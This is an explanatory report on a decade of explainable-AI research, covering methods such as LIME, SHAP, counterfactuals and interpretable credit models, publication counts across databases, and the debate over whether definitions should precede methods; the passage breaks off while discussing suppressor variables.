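# A decade of research on explaining AI systems: how much has been published, and why researchers still disagree

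## What research on explaining AI is, and what agreement would mean

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand how an AI system behaves and why it gives its outputs. These systems may score loan applications, sort images, suggest diagnoses or write text. The explanations range from a one-line reason for rejecting an applicant to a detailed account of how a neural network works. Researchers have published many thousands of papers on the subject since about 2016, but they still don't agree on its vocabulary. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms while others distinguish between them.

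### Why an accurate model can be opaque

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Its engineers gather records of past loans, and a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The engineers then test the model on loans they kept out of training. This procedure measures only accuracy, so a model can pass even if a person couldn't read any of its internal numbers as a reason for its predictions.

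The internal state of a modern system can consist of millions of interconnected variables. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that conveying this state to a layperson is extremely challenging. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret.

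A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal workings they do not understand. A model can be a black box because it is complex. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that a company may keep its formula secret, so even a scoring rule that fits on one page can be a black box to the applicant. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on what the observer already knows.

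A good test score does not show that a model works for sensible reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But one prediction they examined relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset that the test posts shared.

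Many opaque systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that the need for explanation comes from "incompleteness", meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system. A bank may want its model to be fair but have no complete formula for fairness, so someone has to check why the model turned down a particular person.

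### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model rates an applicant with an income of £30,000 as too risky. One way to explain that rating is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as income, a score for its part in the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), produces such scores without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the application and runs each one through the bank's model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using only a handful of features and giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the bank's model f, πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the application x, and Ω grows with the complexity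 of g. The feature weights in g are the explanation. They hold only for applications close to this one, so the next applicant may get quite different weights.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced a year later, starts from a base value, the prediction the model would make on average if it had no information about the applicant. It divides the gap between the base value and the actual prediction among the features:

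f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

In an invented example, the base risk of default is 20%. A low income adds 20 points, a short credit history adds 25 and a clean payment record takes off 10, which gives this applicant a risk of 55%. How much income adds can depend on whether credit history is already in the calculation, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, since 23 features have more than eight million subsets, so in practice programs estimate the scores.

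SHAP is attractive because it rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the same additive form, and that only one way of assigning the scores meets three conditions they consider desirable. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions. The theorem determines the scores once a researcher accepts the conditions and a way of simulating missing information, but it doesn't show whether an applicant would understand the result.

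Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which an applicant could act on. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output, such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." It reveals nothing about the model's internal logic. Usually more than one change would have worked, and the smallest may not be the most useful, because some facts about a person are easier to alter than others. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert focus study on explanations under EU data protection law, contains a less polished example, in which the applicant would have moved from the bad credit class to the good one if their checking-account value had been above 0.50 and all else unchanged. An applicant can do little with that value unless it is converted into an amount of money.

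Engineers may instead want to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts work together to produce its outputs. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, re-expresses the network's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In the bank's network, an analyst might find a feature that becomes active for people with few accounts and short histories, and trace how it raises the predicted risk. This could help an engineer find a fault, but the applicant would probably find it less useful than the sentence about £45,000.

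All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training, for a model that was not designed to be understood. The alternative is an interpretable model, designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its decision logic directly. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one built from about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, released by the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features for each. One feature is an external risk estimate, where a lower figure means higher risk. The model adds 0.782 risk points if the figure is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81, and subtracts 1.094 for everyone who has a figure on file. An applicant with a figure of 33 is below all four thresholds and so receives a net 1.799 points. The model combines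 these points into subscales and the subscales into a final risk, and the applicant can check every step.

No separate explanation is needed here, so there is no risk of an unfaithful one, meaning one that does not accurately reflect what the model does. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the messages a credit agency might send about a secret score. In one message, the agency praises the customer for using little credit. In another, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. A customer who reads both cannot tell whether to borrow more or less.

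On the FICO data, where each feature is meaningful on its own, most algorithms, including interpretable ones, tend to perform almost equally well, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Large language models are a harder case. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build many modern systems that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

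### How the field took its name and shape

Explanation was a research problem long before 2016. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Mycin, a medical system for infectious diseases, could answer "why" and "how" questions by showing the chain of rules behind a conclusion, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) recounts. One of its rules linked infection in a patient from the San Joaquin Valley to a possible fungal cause. Mycin could display the rule but had no information on why living there mattered. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that discusses this example, describes how researchers in the 1980s came to reject the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a summary of a program's steps is enough of an explanation. The review also cites a ranking of 15 abilities that medical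 diagnostic systems should have, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for a US Army training game. After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and choose questions about what its platoon was doing.

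Explainable AI (XAI) became the name of a field through DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and funded research under it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The agency presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list questions that a user should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". They propose modifying deep learning to learn explainable features, developing interpretable models, and inferring an explainable model from any black box by experiment. LIME became the standard example of the last strategy. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, says the agency preferred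 "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted effective explanations for human users and an account of the psychology behind them.

The EU gave the field a second push when it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Lawyers dispute whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, but the possibility gave companies and researchers a reason to look for methods. LIME appeared that year and SHAP in 2017. Afroogh and colleagues argue that DARPA's programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable models as something of an afterthought. Their argument concerns the programme's influence more than its plan, which included interpretable models as a separate category.

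### Three levels of evaluation

When there are several explanations of the same refusal, somebody has to decide which is best. In early 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the possible tests of an explanation into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding kind, tests explanations with experts on a real task. Researchers might give loan officers the model's explanations and measure whether the officers catch more of its errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a machine's explanation may help but still be much less useful than a colleague's. The results bear directly on what the bank cares about, but they are slow and expensive to get.

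Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. A volunteer might choose the better of two explanations, or read one and predict what the model will do with a loan applicant. The volunteer scores a point for matching the model's output, even when the model is wrong, because the test measures how well the volunteer understands the model. In another version, the volunteer says what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan.

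In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses or the depth of a decision tree. No people take part, so it requires less time and money than a human study. It suits immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Its value depends on earlier studies with people showing that the stand-in tracks something they can use. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which stand-ins do this, or for which tasks.

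DARPA favoured testing explanations on people. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that an automatic measure would be convenient, but say that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps its users. The programme's proposed measures therefore included user satisfaction, task performance, and whether users could predict what the system would do.

### What a field can agree on

Researchers may disagree about what an explanation is, how to judge one, or what it is for, and agreeing on one of these does not settle the others. If everyone accepted SHAP scores as the definition of a feature attribution, they could still disagree about whether to test the scores on loan officers or by computer. If they agreed to use loan officers, they would still have to ask whether officers are the right people to test, because other people need explanations for different purposes. An applicant may want to understand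 the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time, the three aims Wachter and colleagues set out, while the bank's engineer wants to find faults.

DARPA answered all three questions for its own programme. It defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. It intended these systems for end users and planned to judge them by experiments with users. The wider field did not agree on those answers. Afroogh and colleagues find that some projects aim to build end users' trust, others to help developers debug, and others to meet regulators' demands for accountability, with no agreed measure of success.

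The rest of this report covers each kind of agreement, starting with four views of why researchers have not reached it. The first is that researchers built methods before defining what the methods should achieve, so their results do not build on one another. Others reply that explainability cannot have a single definition, because what explains a decision depends on who is asking and what that person already knows. A third group thinks explaining black-box models is the wrong aim, and would rather build models that people can follow or have experts verify what a system does. A fourth group thinks progress does not depend on agreement, and points to deep learning, where working methods came well before the theory.

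## How many papers there are, and what they contain

Published counts of explainable AI papers range from about 1,500 to more than 18,000. These counts come from bibliometric studies, which count the publications in a database and map how they cite one another. Each team chose its own database, search terms and cut-off date, and the teams defined the field differently.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers, collected using Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers in Scopus, a commercial database, using a search refined over three months with a professional librarian. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,521 of the 3,000 records it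 retrieved from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

| Study | Database | Search | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar | Any two of 20 keywords in the title and abstract, plus curated lists and citation links | To 31 December 2022 | 5,199 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning" | The decade before publication in 2025 | 18,254 |
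| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | "Explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" or "explainability" | 2016–2024 | 1,521 |

Shrinivasa and colleagues also report that Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,781 Scopus publications in *Exploring explainable AI*, and that in 2025 Celepkolu and colleagues analysed 13,961 records from Web of Science, another commercial database. The two Scopus totals, 4,781 and 18,254, appeared within about six months of each other, so growth in the field can explain little of the gap.

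### Why the totals differ

Small differences in the wording of a search can have large effects. Suh and colleagues' search matches papers with "XAI" in the title or abstract. It also matches papers in which a word beginning with "explainab", "interpretab", "understandab" or "transparen" appears within one word of "AI" or "machine learning", written out or abbreviated.

The search returns more than 18,000 papers but misses the two that introduced the field's best-known attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, both discussed in the previous section. The abstract of Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper contains "interpretability", but not near "AI" or "machine learning". The abstract of Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper contains "interpretable model", a phrase the search does not include. The search does find Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, also from the previous section, because its title contains "Interpretable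 Machine Learning".

Jacovi's keyword rule, which requires any two of 20 terms anywhere in the title and abstract, sorts the same three papers differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper passes again because it contains "interpretable machine learning" and "interpretability". The SHAP paper now passes, with "interpretability" and "feature importance". The LIME paper still fails because "interpretable model" is its only match.

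Jacovi required two matches because a single match let in too many unrelated papers. Even "Xai" is ambiguous, since it is also a personal name. In a random sample of 100 papers that passed the two-match rule, 99 were about explaining AI, but the rule found only 3,101 papers, about 60% of the final collection. Jacovi then added 766 from reading lists that other researchers had compiled, and picked another 648 by hand from the 2,000 papers that the collection cited most. Jacovi also followed citations in both directions and applied the two-match rule to the results, which added 709 more. A final check removed 25.

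Those extra steps matter because many researchers who study how to explain AI systems don't call their work XAI, so a keyword search alone can miss it. Some wrote before the term was common, and others work in fields with their own vocabulary. Jacovi counts their papers if other researchers treat them as part of the subject.

The total also depends on which kinds of document a team counts. Suh and colleagues included 4,394 preprints, which authors post online before or without formal publication and which make up about a quarter of their total. A paper that appears first as a preprint and later in a journal can also be counted twice unless the duplicate is removed. Suh and colleagues excluded reviews and any paper with "review", "survey" or "overview" in its title. Shrinivasa and colleagues kept 119 reviews, including a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada that is the third most cited paper in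 their dataset. Suh and colleagues' search would have excluded that survey.

Shrinivasa and colleagues' total is better read as a sample than as an estimate of the field's size. They started with 3,000 records and had 1,521 left after removing duplicates and incomplete records, but such a round starting number looks like a limit on how many they downloaded. Their dataset also seems to lack the SHAP paper. It is absent from their list of the ten most cited works, although in Jacovi's collection, XAI researchers in computer science cite it more than any other computer science paper except LIME.

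Searches can also count too many papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) searched Web of Science for the exact phrase "interpretable machine learning" and found 960 publications for 2024. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) searched Scopus for papers with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" anywhere in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 8,097 for 2025. One year of growth and a different database are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The broader search would include a paper that predicts crop yields and mentions in passing that its model is interpretable, even if the paper contributes nothing to research on explanation.

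### Growth in number and growth in share

The field grew quickly after 2017, however researchers define it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two publications in Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2017 and 22 in 2018, followed by rapid growth. For "interpretable machine learning", the yearly count rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. Palar and colleagues also found a marked increase in Scopus from about 2018. They are less clear about which term is more common, reporting that "explainable" overtook "interpretable" in 2022 but also that "interpretable" had the highest count in 2025.

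AI research as a whole has also grown, so these figures do not show whether explanation makes up a larger share of it than before. A fixed set of conferences makes the comparison easier. The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks six: AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, which cover AI or machine learning in general, and AIES and FAccT, which specialise in ethics and fairness. The index uses keywords to find accepted papers on "responsible AI" and sorts them into four topics, one of which is transparency and explainability. The yearly figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last column divides one figure by the other.

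| Year | Transparency and explainability | All responsible AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89 | 329 | 27% |
| 2020 | 134 | 489 | 27% |
| 2021 | 189 | 644 | 29% |
| 2022 | 231 | 696 | 33% |
| 2023 | 393 | 992 | 40% |
| 2024 | 355 | 1,278 | 28% |
| 2025 | 405 | 1,521 | 27% |

The number of papers on transparency and explainability grew about 4.5-fold in six years, or roughly 29% a year. Their share of responsible AI papers climbed to 40% in 2023, then fell back to its starting level in a year when papers on security and safety almost doubled, from 276 to 521. The category is wider than explainable AI, since transparency can mean just disclosing that an AI system is in use. One paper can also count under several topics.

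The number of AI papers overall has grown at a similar pace. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or growth of about 26% a year. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the conferences are not quite the same. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the true growth was probably a little slower than 26%.

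The AI Index has a more direct measure. At the four general conferences, responsible AI papers made up about 8% of all accepted papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019, although it has changed considerably at individual conferences. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. If responsible AI has kept its overall share of the conferences, and explainability has the same share of responsible AI as in 2019, then the number of explainability papers has grown about as fast as the conferences, and most of the increase would be due to the growth of AI research as a whole. Taking 27% of 8% suggests that explainability accounts for roughly 2% of papers at these conferences.

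### Medicine, finance and the flow of citations

Much of the growth has happened outside the main AI conferences, in other disciplines. In Jacovi's collection, the largest spurts outside computer science came in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of papers in medicine grew exponentially. Papers whose authors come from at least two disciplines also make up a growing share of the total, excluding 2016, which was an unusual year. Jacovi assigned each author to the discipline of most of their papers, so a paper by a radiologist and a programmer would count as a collaboration between disciplines.

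Counts for medicine vary as much as counts for the whole field. *Reclaiming XAI as an Innovation in Healthcare* (2025) began with 1,034 Scopus records on healthcare from January 2018 to May 2025, including some duplicates. Fındık's *Research trends and ethical perspectives on explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* analysed 433 Web of Science publications on emergency medicine alone, up to November 2025. A single specialty is unlikely to produce two-fifths of the healthcare literature, so the two searches must have differed in breadth.

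Research on explainable AI in healthcare may not reach doctors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) examined 82 papers in which people evaluated explanations for use in healthcare. Of these, 44 appeared in computer science outlets, 31 in interdisciplinary outlets, and only 7 in healthcare journals.

In finance, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI* maps 90 peer-reviewed articles. It describes a literature that was growing quickly but becoming fragmented, with many studies confined to one application such as credit scoring or fraud detection. In engineering, Palar and colleagues looked at surrogate models, which are fast approximations used in place of slow computer simulations. Few papers combined these models with explainability or interpretability before about 2018, but the number has risen noticeably since.

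Jacovi compared citations between each pair of disciplines in the XAI collection, which gives some idea of whether these communities read each other. Computer science papers cite psychology and mathematics papers more often than the reverse. Computer science and engineering papers cite each other about equally, while papers in medicine and most other disciplines cite computer science far more often than it cites them. This may be because computer scientists borrow ideas about explanation from psychologists and supply methods to doctors.

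When XAI papers in computer science cite other fields, they can rely on a small number of works. A single article, "Accountable Algorithms", receives 44% of their citations to law, and ten works receive 32% of their citations to philosophy. The LIME paper, the computer science paper they cite most, receives only 1.4% of their citations within computer science. Jacovi also found that philosophers writing about XAI favour quite different philosophy papers from the ones computer scientists cite. The two groups may therefore have different texts in mind when they appeal to "the philosophy of explanation".

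Papers in biology, engineering and law get a relatively large share of their citations from research outside XAI, whereas papers in psychology, business and philosophy mostly influence other XAI papers. All of these patterns depend on Semantic Scholar's discipline labels, which contain errors. For example, Jacovi's list of the psychology papers that computer scientists cite most includes a technical paper on gradient-based attribution in deep neural networks. The collection also favours computer science and well-cited papers, as Jacovi acknowledges.

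### Reviews, and reviews of reviews

The volume of papers has led to many reviews, and then to reviews of those reviews. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was meant to summarise only systematic reviews, which follow a stated procedure for finding and selecting studies. The team searched five databases and added one article by hand, which gave 230 results. After removing 33 duplicates, they excluded 146 articles based on titles and abstracts, noting that many used the right keywords but did not address the subject in any depth. A quality check removed 11 more, leaving 40 reviews, whose reference lists led to another 27. The search ended in December 2022, so it misses the years with the most publications. While finishing their article, the team found another overview of the whole field, by Saeed and Omlin.

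Researchers often cite these overviews. The most cited work in Shrinivasa and colleagues' dataset is a 2020 survey of concepts and taxonomies by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, with 8,402 citations, compared with 4,905 for LIME. At least three more of the ten most cited works are surveys or reviews. This suggests that newcomers need a guide to the literature, and perhaps that many papers cite a survey instead of defining their terms.

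The tertiary review sorted methods by features such as the type of data they accept and the form of explanation they produce. It then recorded which combinations researchers had studied and identified 14 that remained open. The resulting grid can help researchers find gaps to fill, but it does not settle the field's disputes. A tick in a cell means only that a method exists, so two methods that give contradictory explanations of the same prediction would both be ticked.

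### What 617 conference papers contain

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied what researchers do in these papers, using a sample from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable", then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models. They then used the model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers that remained. They say the sample covers 2023 and 2024, but their results table lists ICLR for 2024 and 2025.

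As a check, the team ran the same procedure on 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

| Claim made in the paper | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main contribution is a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| It gives a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| It tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
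| It proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| It is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |

New methods dominate at every venue, and formal definitions are rare. The question about definitions asked for a mathematical one, so a paper that defined "explainable" carefully but only in prose would get a "no". User studies are more common at CVPR and ACL, but the numbers there are small. The team reports 79 relevant papers among the 2,871 at CVPR and 108 among the 1,978 at ACL. Most of the CVPR percentages correspond to exact fractions of 26, which suggests that they are based on only 26 papers. If so, the 19% for user studies is five papers.

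The questions concern what authors claim. "It tests faithfulness" means that the authors say they checked whether their explanations reflect what the model does. The check may have been poor, and two papers that both report such a check may not have run comparable tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they did not ask the language model to judge scientific merit.

They also tested the language model's accuracy by drawing 25 random pairs of a paper and a question and answering them by hand. Their answers agreed with the model's on 22 of the 25 (88%). This is reasonable evidence that the model was not guessing, but weak evidence for any particular percentage in the table. With only 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers checked, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

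The check also averages over 20 questions, with little more than one test per question. Some questions are easy, such as whether a paper deals with speech recognition, while others require judgement. Even a modest error rate can badly distort the figures for rare features. If no paper had included a user study and the model had wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, the survey would have reported user studies in 12% of papers, about the same as the 11% it did report. Nothing indicates that the errors fell this way, but 25 checks are too few to rule it out. The figure for new methods is more reliable, because only a very large number of mistakes could turn a minority into 77%.

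The results were similar across conferences, with the share of papers that had a user study, for example, ranging only from 9% to 11%. The averages are therefore less likely to reflect one unusual conference, though a language model that misreads a question would probably make the same mistake for every conference. The choice of venues also affects the share of papers with user studies, because researchers in human-computer interaction run more of them and the survey left out their conferences. Suh and colleagues' keyword search of Scopus gave a much lower figure, with only 0.7% of papers tested on people.

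The largest group of papers in the survey, 31%, dealt with explanations in terms of concepts, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Feature attribution, the approach of LIME and SHAP, accounted for 18%. The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 8% to 17% at ICML between 2023 and 2024, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025.

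Those percentages imply more than a hundred papers on mechanistic interpretability at three conferences over about two years. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They point out that many researchers do such work without using the name, and that much of it has appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list, so database counts greatly understate the amount of work. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also brings in irrelevant papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers use similar words for explanations unrelated to neural networks.

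The language model classed about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. This is hard to reconcile with Afroogh and colleagues' view that interpretable models became an afterthought. Conference research may have changed, or many authors may call a neural network interpretable because they added a component that people can inspect. The survey has no separate check on this question, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

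### What volume can show about agreement

Publication counts can show how much attention a subject receives and which words its authors use. Jacovi found that by 2022 researchers had settled on enough common keywords to make automatic searches fairly reliable. But a keyword search would group together two papers that use "explainability" in their abstracts, even if their authors mean different things by it.

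Thousands of papers could all apply the same accepted definition and test to different problems, as happens in mature fields, so a large output does not prove disagreement either. The conference survey gives some reason to doubt that XAI works this way, since few papers state a formal definition and about one in six proposes a new way of measuring explanations. But authors who leave out a definition may share one they consider too obvious to state.

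Moshkovitz and colleagues take the gap between 77% and 11% as a sign that researchers have been building methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Someone who thinks a young field should try many ideas first could see no problem in the same numbers. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether later researchers could build on the earlier results, which a count of papers doesn't show.

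## The view that definitions must come before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argued at the ICML conference in July 2026 that researchers working on explaining AI can rarely test earlier results against the same standard and improve on them. They think the field works in the wrong order, because researchers publish a method without first defining what it should achieve. Nobody can then tell whether the next method is better. Their criticism applies to methods that researchers promise will be useful to stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in an AI system. They exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding, and they aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods.

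In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), one of the team, traces the argument to a 2023 workshop on explainable AI in practice. The organisers asked for papers on real applications and were surprised by how few they received. Srinivas contrasts explainable AI, which has no agreed measure of progress, with computer vision, where researchers agreed to measure it by scores on ImageNet, an image-classification contest.

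Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, had already made a similar complaint. They describe a typical paper that opens with the claim that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or for finding bugs. It then presents some theorems and attractive pictures, and reports that the new method wins on a benchmark its own authors invented. Freiesleben and König call such benchmarks "advertisement space". Ordinary machine learning benchmarks compare predictions with known right answers, but nobody has a list of right explanations. Researchers therefore pick a property, optimise their method for it, and use it to judge methods designed for other purposes.

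Suppose one team shows that its method beats LIME at finding the pixels that most affect a model's output, and another shows that its method beats LIME at giving stable results. Both findings may be true, but a reader can't tell which new method is better, or whether either would help a doctor.

### Definitions missing at three levels

Moshkovitz and colleagues find definitions missing at three levels, the most general of which is explanation itself. Researchers have not agreed on whether any information about a model can count as an explanation, or how much the answer depends on the user and the task.

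Particular types of explanation also lack clear definitions. Feature attribution has no accepted formal definition, and researchers who extract "concepts" from neural networks often don't specify what a concept is. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare feature attribution with computability. In the 1930s mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of a computable function and then proved them equivalent, which gave them good reason to think they had captured the informal idea. Feature attribution methods, by contrast, are all meant to identify which features are important for a prediction, but their results differ so much that they can't all be formalising the same idea.

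Researchers can also justify a definition, as Bordt and colleagues describe, by listing the properties any good definition must have and proving that only one candidate has them. Lundberg and Lee proved a theorem of this kind about SHAP, but it hasn't ended the dispute. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard such lists as useful sanity checks that don't settle what a correct explanation would be. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go further and call the use of Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, a prime example of provable lack of rigour.

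The third level is the free parameters, the settings a user has to choose before running a method. LIME fits its simple model to altered copies of the input, and the user has to decide how close a copy must be to count. In an invented example, a bank's model gives a default risk of 55% for every income below £45,000 and 20% for all other incomes. The applicant earns £30,000. If only copies within £10,000 of that income count, they all return 55%, so LIME fits a flat line and gives income a weight of zero. If copies up to £60,000 count, some return 20%, so the line slopes downwards and income appears to matter a good deal. Both results follow LIME's formula. Wachter and colleagues found that local approximations of this kind can give widely varying estimates of importance even when a model has a single variable.

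Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. An engineer has to choose the autoencoder's architecture and how many features may be active at once. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that no formal account connects these choices to what the resulting features explain.

### An aim that fits in a formula

Counterfactual explanations show what a definition can do. Wachter and colleagues define the task as finding an altered input x′ that solves

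arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f is the bank's model and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ, which gives the squared term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals, and the applicant can see all of them.

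The distance needs a definition too, because pounds and years have no common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice,

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and two years for credit history. Raising income from £30,000 to £45,000 then counts as 1.5, and adding four years of credit history counts as 2. If either change alone would get the applicant the loan, the explanation should mention income. This measure also tends to favour changing a few features over changing many, which keeps the explanation short.

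Once the aim is written down, two researchers can compare their programs by checking whose counterfactual reaches the target with the smaller change. Bordt and colleagues count counterfactuals among the post-hoc explanations with a clear interpretation. The limits of counterfactuals are also clear, because one that holds for one applicant may not hold for another.

### An input with two defensible scores

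Feature attribution lacks this clarity even for a model that consists of one subtraction. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, set out an example that becomes very simple when all its coefficients equal one. The model has to predict z from two inputs:

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

Suppose z is the severity of a disease and x₁ is the level of a marker in the blood. The marker rises with the disease, but it also has a natural baseline n, which is 5 for one sex and 3 for the other. The disease is equally common and severe in both sexes. The second input, x₂, is the baseline n.

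A patient with severity 3 and baseline 5 has a marker level of 8, and so does a patient with severity 5 and baseline 3. The marker level alone doesn't distinguish them, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ gives every patient's exact severity, because (z + n) − n = z. If z and n are independent and have the same variance, a linear model accounts for half of the variance in z using x₁ alone, none using x₂ alone, and all of it using both. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

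An engineer could reasonably call x₂ important, because it has as large a weight in the model as x₁ and the predictions get worse without it. A doctor could just as reasonably disagree, because a patient's baseline gives no information about whether the patient is ill. If a program reports a high importance score for x₂, the doctor may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

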